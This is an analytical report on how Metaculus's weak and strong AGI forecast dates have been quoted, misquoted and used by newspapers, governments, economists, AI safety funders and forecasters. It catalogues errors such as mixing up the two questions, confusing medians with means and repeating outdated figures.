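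Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put AGI twenty years later than Metaculus did. If they tend to underestimate AI, Metaculus's earlier date deserves somewhat more weight than the superforecasters' reputation suggests. But the experiment covered only test scores a year or a few years ahead, and Vasco Grilo's figures show that the Metaculus crowd has done poorly on some other AI questions.

None of this affects RAND's main advice to prepare for several possible futures and decide in advance what evidence would change the plan. Its examples of such evidence, which officials could monitor without using forecasts, are AI systems that independently complete software projects lasting several weeks and AI that does more than half of all AI research.

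### A cybersecurity paper that looked up the date

*Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) is mostly about how criminals could use chatbots to write malware and fraudulent emails. A later part, on the long-term risks of AI, has a table of six estimates of how soon AGI might arrive. They come from Hinton, OpenAI, the Google DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis, Cotra, a survey of 738 AI researchers and Metaculus.

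The Metaculus entry gives the strong question's full title and reports a median of 2032. It adds that these forecasts change constantly and that 2032 was current "at the time of publishing". The paper came out in May 2024, but its reference gives an access date of 15 December 2023. The five-month gap probably made no difference, since the median was close to the start of 2032 in both January and December 2024. Readers can check the number using the title, the statistic and the access date.

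The document credits Roser's article at Our World in Data as an inspiration for its table comparing forecasts. Others who borrowed from Roser kept the 2040 median he had reported in November 2022. The document uses a more recent figure from Metaculus, which avoided an error of eight years.

The paper handles Cotra's forecast less carefully. Its table gives her model a median of about 2055, taken from a summary published in 2021, although she had moved her own median to 2040 in 2022. The table therefore shows a gap of 23 years between her and Metaculus, which would have been eight years with her newer figure.

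Other details in the paper make it less clear what the Metaculus date means. The table's caption labels all six entries as expert opinions, although the Metaculus row accurately describes a community of forecasters with a strong record. The paper also defines AGI as a single system that can do anything from writing essays to cooking dinner to carrying out original scientific research, while the strong question requires neither cooking nor research.

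The paper concludes from the table that there is a clear consensus that AGI will very likely arrive this century, and probably much sooner. But the six sources were hand-picked, and at least two are companies or executives trying to build AGI, so they cannot establish a consensus. The paper's recommendations are easier to defend. It recommends that AI companies commit in advance to safety measures that take effect when their systems reach dangerous levels of ability, and that they protect those systems from theft. Both would be sensible even if AGI were decades away, because dangerous abilities could come first.

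### British government papers

In October 2023, shortly before hosting an international summit on AI safety, the British government published a discussion paper on the most advanced AI systems. The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence, wrote an annex to it, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, after consulting more than 50 experts. The annex cites Metaculus's weak AGI question but does not give its median forecast.

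The annex reports that surveys from 2011 to 2022 gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by dates ranging from 2040 to 2068, but says some public surveys and prediction platforms expect AGI "much sooner". A footnote supporting the second claim gives the weak question's full title and says the office consulted it that month.

In October 2023, the median forecast for the weak AGI question was probably a date in 2026, since it was January 2026 in spring 2023 and December 2026 at the end of 2024. That is at least 14 years before the earliest survey date, while the strong question's median, around the start of 2032, was only about eight years before it. "Sooner" would have been correct with either question, but much of the gap for the weak question exists because it is about passing a set of four tests, while the surveys are about human-level AI. The word "weakly" appears only in the footnote.

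The annex also has a chart of the terms British intelligence analysts use for probabilities. On this scale, 40% to 50% is a "realistic possibility", and "likely or probable" begins at 55%. By that standard, a median of 2026 meant that Metaculus users saw weakly general AI by then as a realistic possibility, which is more cautious than saying they expected it.

Because the sentence left out the year, it was still true when the government updated the web page in April 2025, whereas a printed median would probably have been out of date. But readers cannot tell how large the disagreement was without following the footnote, and the live page will show them a newer forecast than the one the office saw.

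The annex makes very little use of Metaculus. The experts the office consulted gave dates for AGI from 2025 to 2070, and some said it would never arrive. Several who worked at leading AI companies thought some form of AGI was possible within five to ten years. The office warns that these outside experts are not a representative sample. It also points out that many people who say AGI is imminent have a commercial interest in the technology.

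The office calls numerical forecasts a limited tool that often overestimates or underestimates technological progress, and says they may miss the effects of regulation, public attitudes and combinations of AI systems. It also questions whether AGI is a useful focus, since a system can be dangerous without matching people at everything. The rest of the annex covers particular abilities and five scenarios for 2030, neither of which requires a date for AGI.

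The UK government's discussion paper itself, *Frontier AI*, cites three other kinds of evidence on AGI dates. Several leading AI companies believe they may build AGI this decade. In some surveys of machine learning researchers, the median respondent gives human-level AI more than a 10% chance by 2035, and some forecasts based on computing costs and research spending reach a similar figure. The paper adds that the surveys have critics, and that many researchers, if not most, do not expect AI to match humans' general abilities within twenty years.

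Few documents that discuss AGI dates use a 10% chance, as the government did here. This let it say that AGI within twelve years was worth taking seriously, without saying that it was likely. Greg Colbourn later argued that people trying to prevent a catastrophe should plan around this kind of early date. Metaculus would have supported a much stronger claim, because forecasters on the strong question gave AGI more than an even chance by 2035.

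Both papers state on their opening pages that they are not government policy, so neither shows that the British government expects AGI by any of these dates. The discussion paper also states that it does not represent the views of the outside experts who reviewed it, including Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. Two papers from one country are also too few to show how governments in general use Metaculus.

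### An economist who relied on Hinton and Altman

Economists who write for policymakers also need a date for AGI, if only to show that it is worth discussing. Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia wrote *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) for a conference that the International Monetary Fund organised with the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington think tank. The paper gives his own views, not the organisers'.

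In his section on predictions of AGI, Korinek refers to a survey in which AI researchers in the 2010s gave a median date in the second half of the century. He also cites Hinton, who said in 2023 that AGI might take 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said in early 2024 that it would take about five. Korinek adds that the general public has similar expectations.

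He could have cited Metaculus, whose strong median was probably close to the start of 2032 throughout 2024. That date falls between Altman's estimate, which points to 2029, and the middle of Hinton's range, which runs from 2028 to 2043. Economists know Hinton and Altman much better than an anonymous crowd. But Altman runs a company that gains from the belief that AGI is near, the conflict of interest the British annex warned about.

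Korinek's argument depends more on the definition of AGI than on the date. He describes today's economy with the equation Y = A F(K, L), where output Y depends on technology A, capital K and labour L. Capital can grow quickly but the supply of workers cannot, so workers are scarce and their wages rise as technology improves. To describe the economy after AGI, he replaces L with L + M, where M stands for machines that can do anything a worker can. Companies can then add machines whenever they need more labour, so workers are no longer scarce and their wages no longer have to rise with output.

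That step requires AI that can replace people in practically every job, and Korinek assumes that robots will soon follow to do the physical work. A system could pass either set of Metaculus tests and still fall well short of that. Human workers would then still be scarce, and the old equation would still describe their wages.

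## Common errors: the wrong question, the wrong statistic, an old figure

Most misquotations of the Metaculus AGI dates come from one of three mistakes. The writer uses the wrong question, takes the wrong number from the right question, or repeats a number after the forecast has moved. Some of these mistakes make AGI look closer and others make it look further away, so readers can't correct for them by always adding or subtracting a few years. The known readings of the two questions give these sizes:

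| Error | Size |
|---|---|
| Giving the weak median as the date for AGI in general | 3 to 6 years too early since 2023; almost 15 in spring 2022 |
| Continuing a series of strong medians with a weak one | More than 5 years too early in the clearest case |
| Taking the 25% date for the median | Strong question: 2½ to almost 5 years too early; weak question: about 1 to 1½ |
| Taking a mean for the median | At least 4 years too late for the strong question in December 2024 |
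| Repeating an old median | From a couple of months to more than 2 years, in either direction, within about half a year |
| Repeating "years away" without the year of writing | 1 year too late for each year that has passed, plus or minus any change in the median |

### The weak date in place of the strong one

The first error is as large as the gap between the two medians. Both dates for spring 2023 come from The Decoder. For July 2025, the weak date comes from Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020), and the strong date comes from AISafety.info's *When do experts think human-level AI will be created*, which gives only the year. The March 2026 dates come from a list that Longterm Wiki copied.

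| Date of reading | Weak median | Strong median | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | 5 years 9 months |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | 2033 | About 6 years |
| Late October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 5 years 8 months |
| March 2026 | April 2028 | August 2032 | 4 years 4 months |
| Mid-2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 | 4 years 8 months |
| July to October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 3 years 2 months |

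The gap between the weak and strong medians first narrowed between October 2025 and mid-2026, mainly because the weak median moved eight months later, while the strong one moved four months earlier. Both then moved earlier, the strong median by more than two years and the weak one by less than ten months.

Confusing the weak and strong questions now produces a smaller error in years than it did in spring 2023, but a larger one in proportion. The forecast date for the strong system was then about three times as far away as the date for the weak one, and in the latest copy it is roughly four times as far away. A writer who confuses the two questions would now tell readers to expect AGI in about a year, when the strong forecast is about four years.

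Either date can be quoted correctly, but The Decoder's headline about "human-like AI by 2026" attached the date from the weak AGI question to a description that fits neither question. AISafety.info, a volunteer-run site that answers questions about AI risk, avoids this error in one sentence, which gives both medians, 2033 and 2027, says which event each refers to, and dates the figures to July 2025. The site leaves out the ranges and lists the forecast under a title about "experts", though a footnote explains that Metaculus combines many individuals' predictions.

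### Two questions in one series

A history of the forecast can go wrong by switching questions partway through. ARK Invest switched questions when it extended its chart back before the strong question existed, though it disclosed the conversion in a footnote. Longterm Wiki's *AGI Timeline* makes the switch less visibly.

Longterm Wiki is a largely machine-written reference site about AI. Its stored copies of the Metaculus pages have held up well, but its own articles are much less reliable. *AGI Timeline* has a column headed "Metaculus Median", which looks like one continuous record:

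| Year | Median in the article | What Metaculus showed |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 or later | Neither question was open |
| 2022 | 2055 | Strong: 2058 in March, 2040 in July and November |
| 2023 | 2040 | Strong: October 2031 in spring |
| 2024 | 2035 | Strong: about the start of 2032 in both January and December |
| 2025 | 2030 | Strong: April 2030 in February, June 2033 in late October |
| 2026 | November 2027 | Weak: October 2027 in late October 2025, April 2028 in March 2026. Strong: April 2033 in February 2026 |

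The 2030 figure fits only the strong question, and the November 2027 figure fits only the weak one. The number of forecasters also suggests that the 2027 date comes from the weak question. Longterm Wiki attributes that date to more than 1,700 people, and in both October 2025 and March 2026 Metaculus counted about 1,700 forecasters on the weak question and 1,800 on the strong one.

The switch makes the last date more than five years too early for the series it is meant to continue. It also reverses the trend. Longterm Wiki reports that the median moved three years earlier between 2025 and 2026, but the strong median moved three years later from February 2025 to February 2026. Anyone plotting the column would see an unbroken fall from 2018 to 2026, and might extend it as ARK did.

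The earlier rows are also unreliable. The 2023 figure is about eight years later than that spring's median, and may be Roser's 2040 figure assigned to the wrong year. The 2018 figure can't come from either of Metaculus's AGI questions. Metaculus did take forecasts on human-machine intelligence parity in 2018, but the figure more likely comes from the familiar estimate that AGI was 50 years away, which gives 2070 if counted from 2020.

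Elsewhere in the same article, Longterm Wiki gives the Metaculus forecast as "approximately 2040-2045". A student or a chatbot could therefore cite the same page for 2027, 2030 or 2045.

### Why the mean is later than the median

The mean of a forecast is the average of all its possible dates, each weighted by its probability. Forecasts of AGI have a long tail of late dates but no comparable tail of early ones, because the earliest possible date is roughly today. The long tail makes the mean later but barely affects the median.

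The weak question's forecast in July 2025 shows by how much. Metaculus gave the dates that divide it into quarters, and put 1.5% of the probability after 2200, where the scale ends. To estimate a mean, place each of the first three quarters at the middle of its range, and suppose that the part between May 2030 and 2200 averages out at 2040:

| Part of the forecast | Probability | Date used |
|---|---|---|
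| Up to 28 December 2025 | 25% | October 2025 |
| From then to 2 May 2027 | 25% | August 2026 |
| From then to 9 May 2030 | 25% | November 2028 |
| From then to 2200 | 23.5% | 2040 |
| After 2200 | 1.5% | 2200 |

Weighting the dates this way gives a mean of about September 2032, more than five years after the median of May 2027. The last row accounts for about two and a half of those years. If the fourth row averaged 2050 instead, the mean would move to the start of 2035 and the median would not change.

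A month later, Metaculus showed 2.3% of the probability after 2200, up from 1.5%. The median had moved thirteen days earlier, to 19 April 2027, but the extra 0.8 percentage points would by themselves have pushed the mean more than a year later. A reporter quoting the median would have written that forecasters had barely changed their minds, while one quoting the mean would have written that they now expected AGI later.

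One reason to keep the figure from Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* separate from the Metaculus date is that Manifold's figure is an average and the Metaculus date is a median. In April 2026, Manifold gave an "expected" year of 2036.4 for the event in the strong question. The Metaculus median was August 2032 in March and February 2033 that summer. Manifold's traders may have expected the event later, but an average would have been later than a median even if the two groups had agreed completely.

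The best-known case of this mistake gives the right number with the wrong label. The 80,000 Hours caption calls the five-year wait a "mean estimate" when it is the median, and Longterm Wiki repeats the sentence word for word. A careful reader who believed the label would conclude that the median must be well under five years away, and would be wrong by years.

### The 25% date and the missing range

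A writer who gave the 25% date as the year forecasters "expect" AGI would be giving a date earlier than the median. On the strong question, the gap has been between two years seven months and four years eight months in every copy that shows both dates. On the weak question, it has been eleven to nineteen months. No clear example of this error has been found, and those who use the earlier date, such as Todd and Aguirre, generally give its probability.

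A more common mistake is to read the 25% as a share of forecasters. *AGI Timelines*, a newsletter issue from February 2026, gives the strong question's 25% date as 2027 and says that "one in four forecasters" thinks AGI is less than eighteen months away. The percentage is the probability that the combined forecast gives to AGI arriving by that date. If every forecaster gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, the combined forecast would also be 25%, even though none of them thought AGI was likely by then.

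A forecasting blog post that Longterm Wiki copied makes the same error, describing the interval from December 2026 to March 2039 as the spread of "individual predictions". The post still informs readers better than most, because it gives the interval beside the median of mid-2030 and mentions the high uncertainty. Disagreement between forecasters and each forecaster's own uncertainty both widen the combined range, and readers can't tell from the range how much each contributes.

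A median quoted without its range is accurate, but it leaves out changes a reader might care about. In mid-2026, the middle half of the Metaculus forecast for the strong question ran from March 2029 to June 2041, just over twelve years. In the latest copy, it runs from March 2028 to October 2036, about eight and a half years. The median moved a little over two years earlier, while the 75% date moved almost five. Forecasters had come to think a late arrival much less likely, and someone comparing only the medians would miss over half of the shift in the 75% date.

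Seeing the range also prepares readers for later changes in the median. In December 2024, the middle half for the strong question ran from July 2027 to April 2043. Every median since then has fallen within that range, the earliest being April 2030 and the latest June 2033.

### Which combined forecast people quoted

Metaculus has produced more than one combined forecast for the same question, so two writers could in principle have quoted that question on the same day and given different dates. According to its FAQ, Metaculus calculated a "Metaculus Prediction" alongside the community prediction, using a model that adjusted and weighted each user's forecasts with the aim of beating even the best forecasters. Metaculus deprecated the Metaculus Prediction in November 2024 and now shows it only in its Aggregation Explorer tool.

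The Metaculus Prediction and the community prediction are easy to confuse, because "the Metaculus prediction" is also the natural name for the number on the page. But none of the quotations traced here seems to have used the wrong one. The Decoder attributes its dates to the "Metaculus community", and the later figures from 80,000 Hours, RAND and the others match copies of the community prediction. For questions that resolved in 2021, the two forecasts had nearly identical Brier scores, 0.107 for the Metaculus Prediction and 0.108 for the community prediction. These similar scores don't prove that the forecasts agreed on AGI, where a model could treat the long tail quite differently.

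Metaculus can include bots in the combined forecast, but labels the forecast when it does. It now also withdraws forecasts that users don't renew, by default after 10% of a question's lifetime. The weak AGI question opened in 2020 and closes in 2200, so its forecasts last eighteen years by default and none can have expired yet. The date can shift despite old forecasts only because Metaculus gives recent ones more weight.

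### A similar mistake about "AI 2027"

Newspapers made a more consequential mistake with another well-known AGI date. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI automates its own development in 2027 and soon becomes superintelligent. The group considered 2027 the most likely single year (the mode), but Kokotajlo's median for AGI was already 2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was 2031.

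The mode and median of the same forecast can be years apart. In the invented forecast used earlier to explain medians, the most likely year is 2027 and the median is the end of 2030. If a newspaper reported the mode in April and then the median in January, the forecast would appear to have moved almost four years later, even though it hadn't changed.

Something similar happened after the group released a new model in December 2025. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, a syndicated Guardian story, reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back" his timeline. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* compared the old 2027 date with a revised date of 2034 for superintelligence.

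In January 2026 the AI Futures Project replied with *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The group objected that these and other papers had compared the year it previously considered most likely with the new model's output, and had treated that output as Kokotajlo's view. The group's website had been running the model with Lifland's assumptions, which gave later dates.

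Kokotajlo had come to expect AGI later. His median moved from 2028 to December 2030, about two and a half years, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to January 2035. The Independent's estimate of "about a three-year delay" was therefore reasonable. The comparison between 2027 and 2034 misleadingly suggested a seven-year delay, because the two dates were different statistics from different forecasters. Even comparing the 2027 mode with Kokotajlo's own new median would overstate his shift by a year, because his earlier median was 2028.

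The group accepted part of the blame, admitting that it hadn't displayed its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently. Reporters have less excuse for this error with Metaculus, since the median is the headline number on the page.

### How a correct quotation goes out of date

The Metaculus median can change a lot between the day a writer looks it up and the day someone reads it. The strong median shifted later by more than two years between February and August 2025, and earlier by more than two years between mid-2026 and the latest copy. Between late October 2025 and February 2026, it shifted earlier by only two months.

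Because Metaculus weights new forecasts so heavily, a few dozen people reacting to the same news can shift the date noticeably, even if hundreds of others leave their forecasts alone.

*Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025* is a prediction market question whose creator cited the median forecast for weak AGI at the time, 18 October 2025. Later in October 2025, Anthony's question page showed a median of 17 October 2027, almost exactly two years after the quoted date.

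Reposting can make an old figure look new. On 18 July 2023, a blog on lifeboat.com reposted the opening of The Decoder's spring story, including the statement that Metaculus "currently predicts" weak human-like AI in January 2026. Readers could take "currently" to mean July, but the figure was already some months old.

Quoting a forecast as "years away" can also mislead, because the reader has to know when to start counting. In February 2025 it was correct to say that the strong median was five years away, meaning 2030. Someone who read that sentence without its date in February 2026 would get 2031, two years earlier than that month's median of April 2033. Someone who read it in August 2026 would get August 2031, about nine months later than the November 2030 median in the latest copy.

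A calendar year such as 2033 is easier to check than "in seven years" because its meaning doesn't change when someone copies it later. A relative figure stays accurate only if the forecast recedes as time passes, as the weak AGI forecast did until mid-2026. "About two years away" is now out of date for that forecast, since its latest median is only about a year away. Giving both the forecast date and the date when the forecast was read, as AISafety.info did, avoids the problem.

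### When the dispute is about the criteria

Some complaints about quoted dates are really about the question being forecast. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak* asks whether the first system to meet the strong criteria will deserve to be called AGI. Its creator worries that a rigid system that cannot develop new abilities for itself might pass. The creator suggests, as a rough standard, that no fundamental limitation should stop a general AI from running a company, developing medicines or fighting a war.

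Traders put the chance that the question is too weak at 76%. The market is tiny, and its creator will settle it mostly by personal judgement, so the percentage is poor evidence of wider opinion. The objection is serious, though, because a writer can report the right median, with its range and date, and still be describing an event that many readers wouldn't call AGI.

Some writers keep the forecast date but change the event it refers to. Halstead did this when he described the forecast as being about AI "better than humans at all relevant tasks". This is a quoting error whatever one thinks AGI should mean, because the description can be checked against the Metaculus criteria. The market on weak AGI by the end of 2025 similarly quoted the Metaculus date, but promised to pay out only if industry experts agreed that weak AGI had arrived. One trader still bet against it because of two Metaculus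 conditions, *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a unified system. Another refused to trade because they considered industry experts biased.

### Checking a quoted date

Four questions catch most of these errors:

1. What event is the date for? Look for the word "weakly", a link to question 3479 or 5121, or a description of the tests.
2. Which number is it: the median, the 25% date, a mean or a most likely year?
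3. On what day did the writer read it? Turn any "years away" into a calendar date, counting from that day.
4. Does it match what Metaculus showed at the time, and what does Metaculus show now?

The February 2026 newsletter is a good test because it looks careful. It reports that the "community median sits at 2031" on Metaculus's "flagship AGI question", down from 2032–33 for most of the previous year, and says that Metaculus updated the figure "this week". This must be the strong question, because the newsletter discusses the weak one separately.

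The date passes the first three checks and fails the fourth. Longterm Wiki's copy from 26 February, about a week later, has a strong median of April 2033. Todd's reading from the same month was also 2033, with a 25% date of 2029 rather than the newsletter's 2027. The forecast could have dropped by two years and recovered within days, but no known reading shows that. More likely, the newsletter used an old pair of figures, since 80,000 Hours had reported the same 2027 and 2031 for December 2024. If so, the "gentle pull-in" that the newsletter attributes to February's new AI models never happened.

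The newsletter's figure of 2031 was about two years too early when the newsletter came out. Checking only today's Metaculus page would have missed the error, because the latest median for strong AGI is November 2030, which is close to 2031.

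## Whether the dates influenced opinion and decisions

Many people have seen the Metaculus dates, and a few researchers have used them as inputs to calculations. There is much less evidence that the dates changed anyone's beliefs about AGI, and no known case of someone changing a career, a grant or a policy because of them.

A quotation shows that a writer saw the date, but writers can quote a date without believing it. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (January 2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, correctly reported that Metaculus put "strong AGI" in 2033. The same post mentions that some of the think tank's scholars think AGI already exists, if it is defined loosely enough to include the coding tool Claude Code.

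Showing that the dates changed beliefs would require knowing what people thought before and after seeing them. The best test would be an experiment in which researchers show the median to one random group but not another, then ask both when they expect AGI. Evidence that the dates changed decisions would be a grant memo, policy paper or personal account that names the date and makes it plausible that a different date would have led to a different choice. No first-person account of this kind turned up. The search did not cover academic studies of how forecasts affect officials or the public, so a suitable experiment may exist.

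### Epoch AI's weight of 0.23

*Literature review of TAI timelines* (Sevilla, 2023) is the most direct evidence that specialists took Metaculus seriously. Epoch AI, whose own model TIME later used, produced the review, and Sevilla presented it on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2023. It covers ten AGI forecasts, five from explicit models and five from people's judgement. Metaculus has a weight of 0.23 among the judgement-based forecasts.

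To set the weights, eight members of staff each estimated how likely it was that each forecaster or group was well calibrated on this problem. Epoch AI scaled each person's answers to add up to 1 and then averaged them:

| Forecast | Average weight | Lowest and highest weight | Chance by 2050 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 | 60% | 2043 |
| Metaculus, strong question | 0.23 | 0.14 to 0.40 | 63% | 2039 |
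| Ajeya Cotra | 0.17 | 0.05 to 0.47 | 60% | 2040 |
| Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy | 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.25 | 44% | 2060 |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2022 | 0.08 | 0.01 to 0.18 | 40% | 2059 |
| All five combined | – | – | 57% | 2045 |

To combine the forecasts, Epoch AI turned each probability into odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Metaculus's 63% becomes 0.63/0.37, or 1.70. Each forecast's odds are then raised to the power of its weight, and the results multiplied together. For 2050, this gives:

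1.70^0.23 × 1.50^0.40 × 1.50^0.17 × 0.79^0.12 × 0.67^0.08 ≈ 1.34

Odds of 1.34 correspond to a probability of 57%.

Removing Metaculus and scaling up the other four weights lowers the combined chance for 2050 by less than two percentage points and moves the median one or two years later. The effect is small because Samotsvety and Cotra, who have more than half the weight, gave similar dates. If Metaculus users had put the chance at 50% instead of 63%, the combined figure would still have been 54%.

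Removing the community forecast doesn't remove the influence of Metaculus's forecasters, though. Samotsvety's members were chosen partly for their strong results on the site.

Metaculus's 0.23 weight does not take into account the five explicit models that Epoch AI also considered. Those models had a separate weighted average, with a median of 2089, in which Metaculus played no direct part. Epoch AI also warned that the weights did not necessarily reflect its staff's overall beliefs about AGI. The weights show that eight specialists trusted Metaculus fairly well, but not that it had changed any of their minds.

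### Whom forum users said they trusted

*Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reported an October 2022 survey in which 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong named the three sources they deferred to most on AGI dates. Respondents most often named Ajeya Cotra and themselves, each at least twice as often as any other source. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Holden Karnofsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano came next, all ahead of Metaculus.

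Clarke had expected Metaculus to rank higher and was glad it didn't. Vasco Grilo pointed out in the comments that Epoch AI's staff had instead given Metaculus more weight than Cotra.

The respondents were volunteers, and one commenter suspected that people like to say they formed their own view. If so, the survey measured whom people claim to defer to. Some respondents may also not have known where their date came from, because Cotra's median and Metaculus's strong median were both 2040 that month. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, a post that invited readers to take the survey, asked people to name their source instead of just saying "median 2040".

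These forum users were among the people most likely to have seen the Metaculus dates, so the low ranking is some evidence against a large effect on belief. But the survey came before the strong median fell to 2031 and most of the quotations traced here appeared. People who follow AI less closely might also defer to Metaculus more, because they have no view of their own.

In a forum thread where a commenter compared the forecasts to a fortune-teller's, another user replied that on unfamiliar topics they would trust Metaculus over their Twitter feed or a newspaper opinion piece. Where they had thought through the arguments, they trusted their own forecasts more, at least in some fields, and they would drop Metaculus "in an instant" for better evidence. The user was describing trust in the site in general and didn't mention any belief about AGI that changed.

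### Economic models that use the forecast

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) uses the strong question's forecast as a direct input. The paper models an economy in which AI will one day take over all human work, and richer households will control more of the AI. Households therefore compete to build up capital before AI arrives, because it will give them a claim on AI labour, and they will lend only at a high interest rate.

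Maresca ran the model with two sets of arrival dates, one from Metaculus and one from Cotra. These are the interest rates in the first year:

| Arrival dates | Competition for AI labour | One-year rate | Thirty-year rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | No | 3.07% | 5.66% |
| Cotra | No | 3.05% | 7.21% |
| Metaculus | Yes | 16.34% | 12.47% |
| Cotra | Yes | 9.85% | 12.22% |

With competition, replacing Cotra's dates with those from Metaculus raises the one-year rate by six and a half percentage points, because Metaculus users thought AGI was more likely to arrive in the next few years. The thirty-year rate, also one of the paper's headline results, hardly changes.

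The model assumes that AI replaces every worker and makes productivity grow by 30% a year, but the strong question requires much less. Maresca also describes Metaculus as "reputation-weighted", which fits the discontinued Metaculus Prediction better than the community prediction.

Maresca's results show what might happen if everyone believed the Metaculus dates. Maresca does not argue that households already behave this way, and says that the average household's beliefs probably differ substantially from either forecast. Maresca also admits that the predicted savings rate, which starts at around 80% of output, is extreme.

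### A spending plan for people who fund AI safety

Grant-makers have a more practical use for a date, because money they save will do little good if AGI arrives first. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) presents a model that calculates how much of their money funders should spend each year. In the model, spending buys safety research and influence over AI developers, and both raise the chance that AGI goes well.

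Users enter their own AGI dates. Next to that input, Cook and Corlouer give the Metaculus figures for 6 October 2022, which were a 25% date of 2030, a median of 2040 and a 75% date of 2072. Their own middle scenario has the same median but a 75% date of 2060, so they didn't simply copy the Metaculus forecast. The recommended spending for the years up to 2030, as an average share of the funder's money per year, depends on the median date and on how hard it is to make AGI safe:

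| Median date for AGI | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | about 25% | about 30% | about 35% |
| 2040 | about 18% | about 12% | about 8% |
| 2050 | about 15% | about 10% | about 5% to 6.5% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were then spending at most 3% a year, so every scenario in the table supports spending more, and the date determines how much more. Half a year later, the strong median had fallen from 2040 to October 2031. A funder who took the median literally and thought the problem was of medium difficulty would have raised annual spending from about 12% to nearly 30%.

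There is no record of a funder doing this. The closest thing to a documented effect is that one of the model's creators, replying to comments on it, hoped to write a follow-up with updated inputs, including "shorter Metaculus timelines", though this would only have changed a number in the model.

Other results suggest that a funder needn't follow the median so closely. Cook later extended the model and found that the best plan changes relatively little when a funder's estimate of the chance of early AGI changes slightly. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses a separate model, in which the best rate never exceeds 5% a year, even when AGI is expected very soon.

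### What bond prices suggest

If investors had acted on the dates, real interest rates (rates after inflation) should have been high. People who expect AI to make them much richer have less reason to save, as do people who expect it to kill them, and when fewer people save, borrowers have to pay more interest. But Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) found that real rates were low for loans of 30 to 50 years. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive in that time or investors were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

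The strong median, whether 2040 or 2031, was well within the period those loans cover. Investors as a whole were evidently not betting that AGI would arrive by then and transform the economy. This is the best evidence against a large effect on decisions, although it doesn't show whether the dates influenced smaller groups such as AI safety funders.

Investors could also have believed the forecast date but doubted that AGI would transform the economy. Metaculus users seemed to hold both views in October 2025, when they forecast rapid progress in AI but relatively little change in the economy.

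### What forecasters say changed their minds

People who publish their own AGI dates often explain why they revised them, and the explanations found for this report mostly concern what AI systems can do. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) relied on data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures the length of the software tasks an AI system can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. That length doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about every 185 days in 2024. Greenblatt concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than before, but without the very large jumps that had seemed possible.

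Company leaders are another source, besides Metaculus, of beliefs about when AGI will arrive. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) opens its scenario by noting that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all expected AGI within five years. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they drew on trend extrapolations, wargames, expert feedback, experience at OpenAI and their own earlier forecasting successes.

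There is now a reason to give those company leaders more credit than sceptics did. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were only a little too optimistic. Todd's own predictions were also too slow. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September 2026.

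The AI Futures Project made its largest recent revision to its timelines in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. The biggest reason for the change was a METR report estimating that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. In their summary, they list six forecasting methods, including extrapolations of AI's research skills and of how much AI speeds up programmers, and none of the six uses Metaculus. They also say that many other factors influenced them, so they may still have looked at it.

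In the same month, the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. It is unclear whether Sentinel's forecasters also consulted Metaculus. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), published by the defence news site Defense One, reported that experts think superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027, and emphasised that AI is speeding up research.

### Who moved whom

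Metaculus users read the same news as everyone else, including articles that quote Metaculus. When the Metaculus median and other people's dates move together, one may have influenced the other, or a new AI system may have shifted both. In a comment on *Literature review of TAI timelines*, Lizka wished it were easier to tell how independent the forecasts were, and assumed that the Metaculus estimate already reflected the others.

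Convergence Analysis, a research group, warned in a 2024 review that agreement between AGI forecasts may partly come from information cascades, in which people copy earlier opinions and later readers mistake the copies for independent evidence. One forecaster tries to prevent this by publishing probabilities closer to what they would believe without deferring to anyone, but admits in *Broad timelines* that their own views are hard to separate from deference because they come from talking to many other people.

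The changes after ChatGPT show how hard it is to tell whether the forecasts influenced opinion. According to Convergence Analysis, Metaculus's strong median moved from 2041 to 2031 in the year to February 2024. The AI researchers' date for human-level AI moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 one. Both groups had just watched AI improve very quickly, which is enough to explain the changes without supposing that one group persuaded the other.

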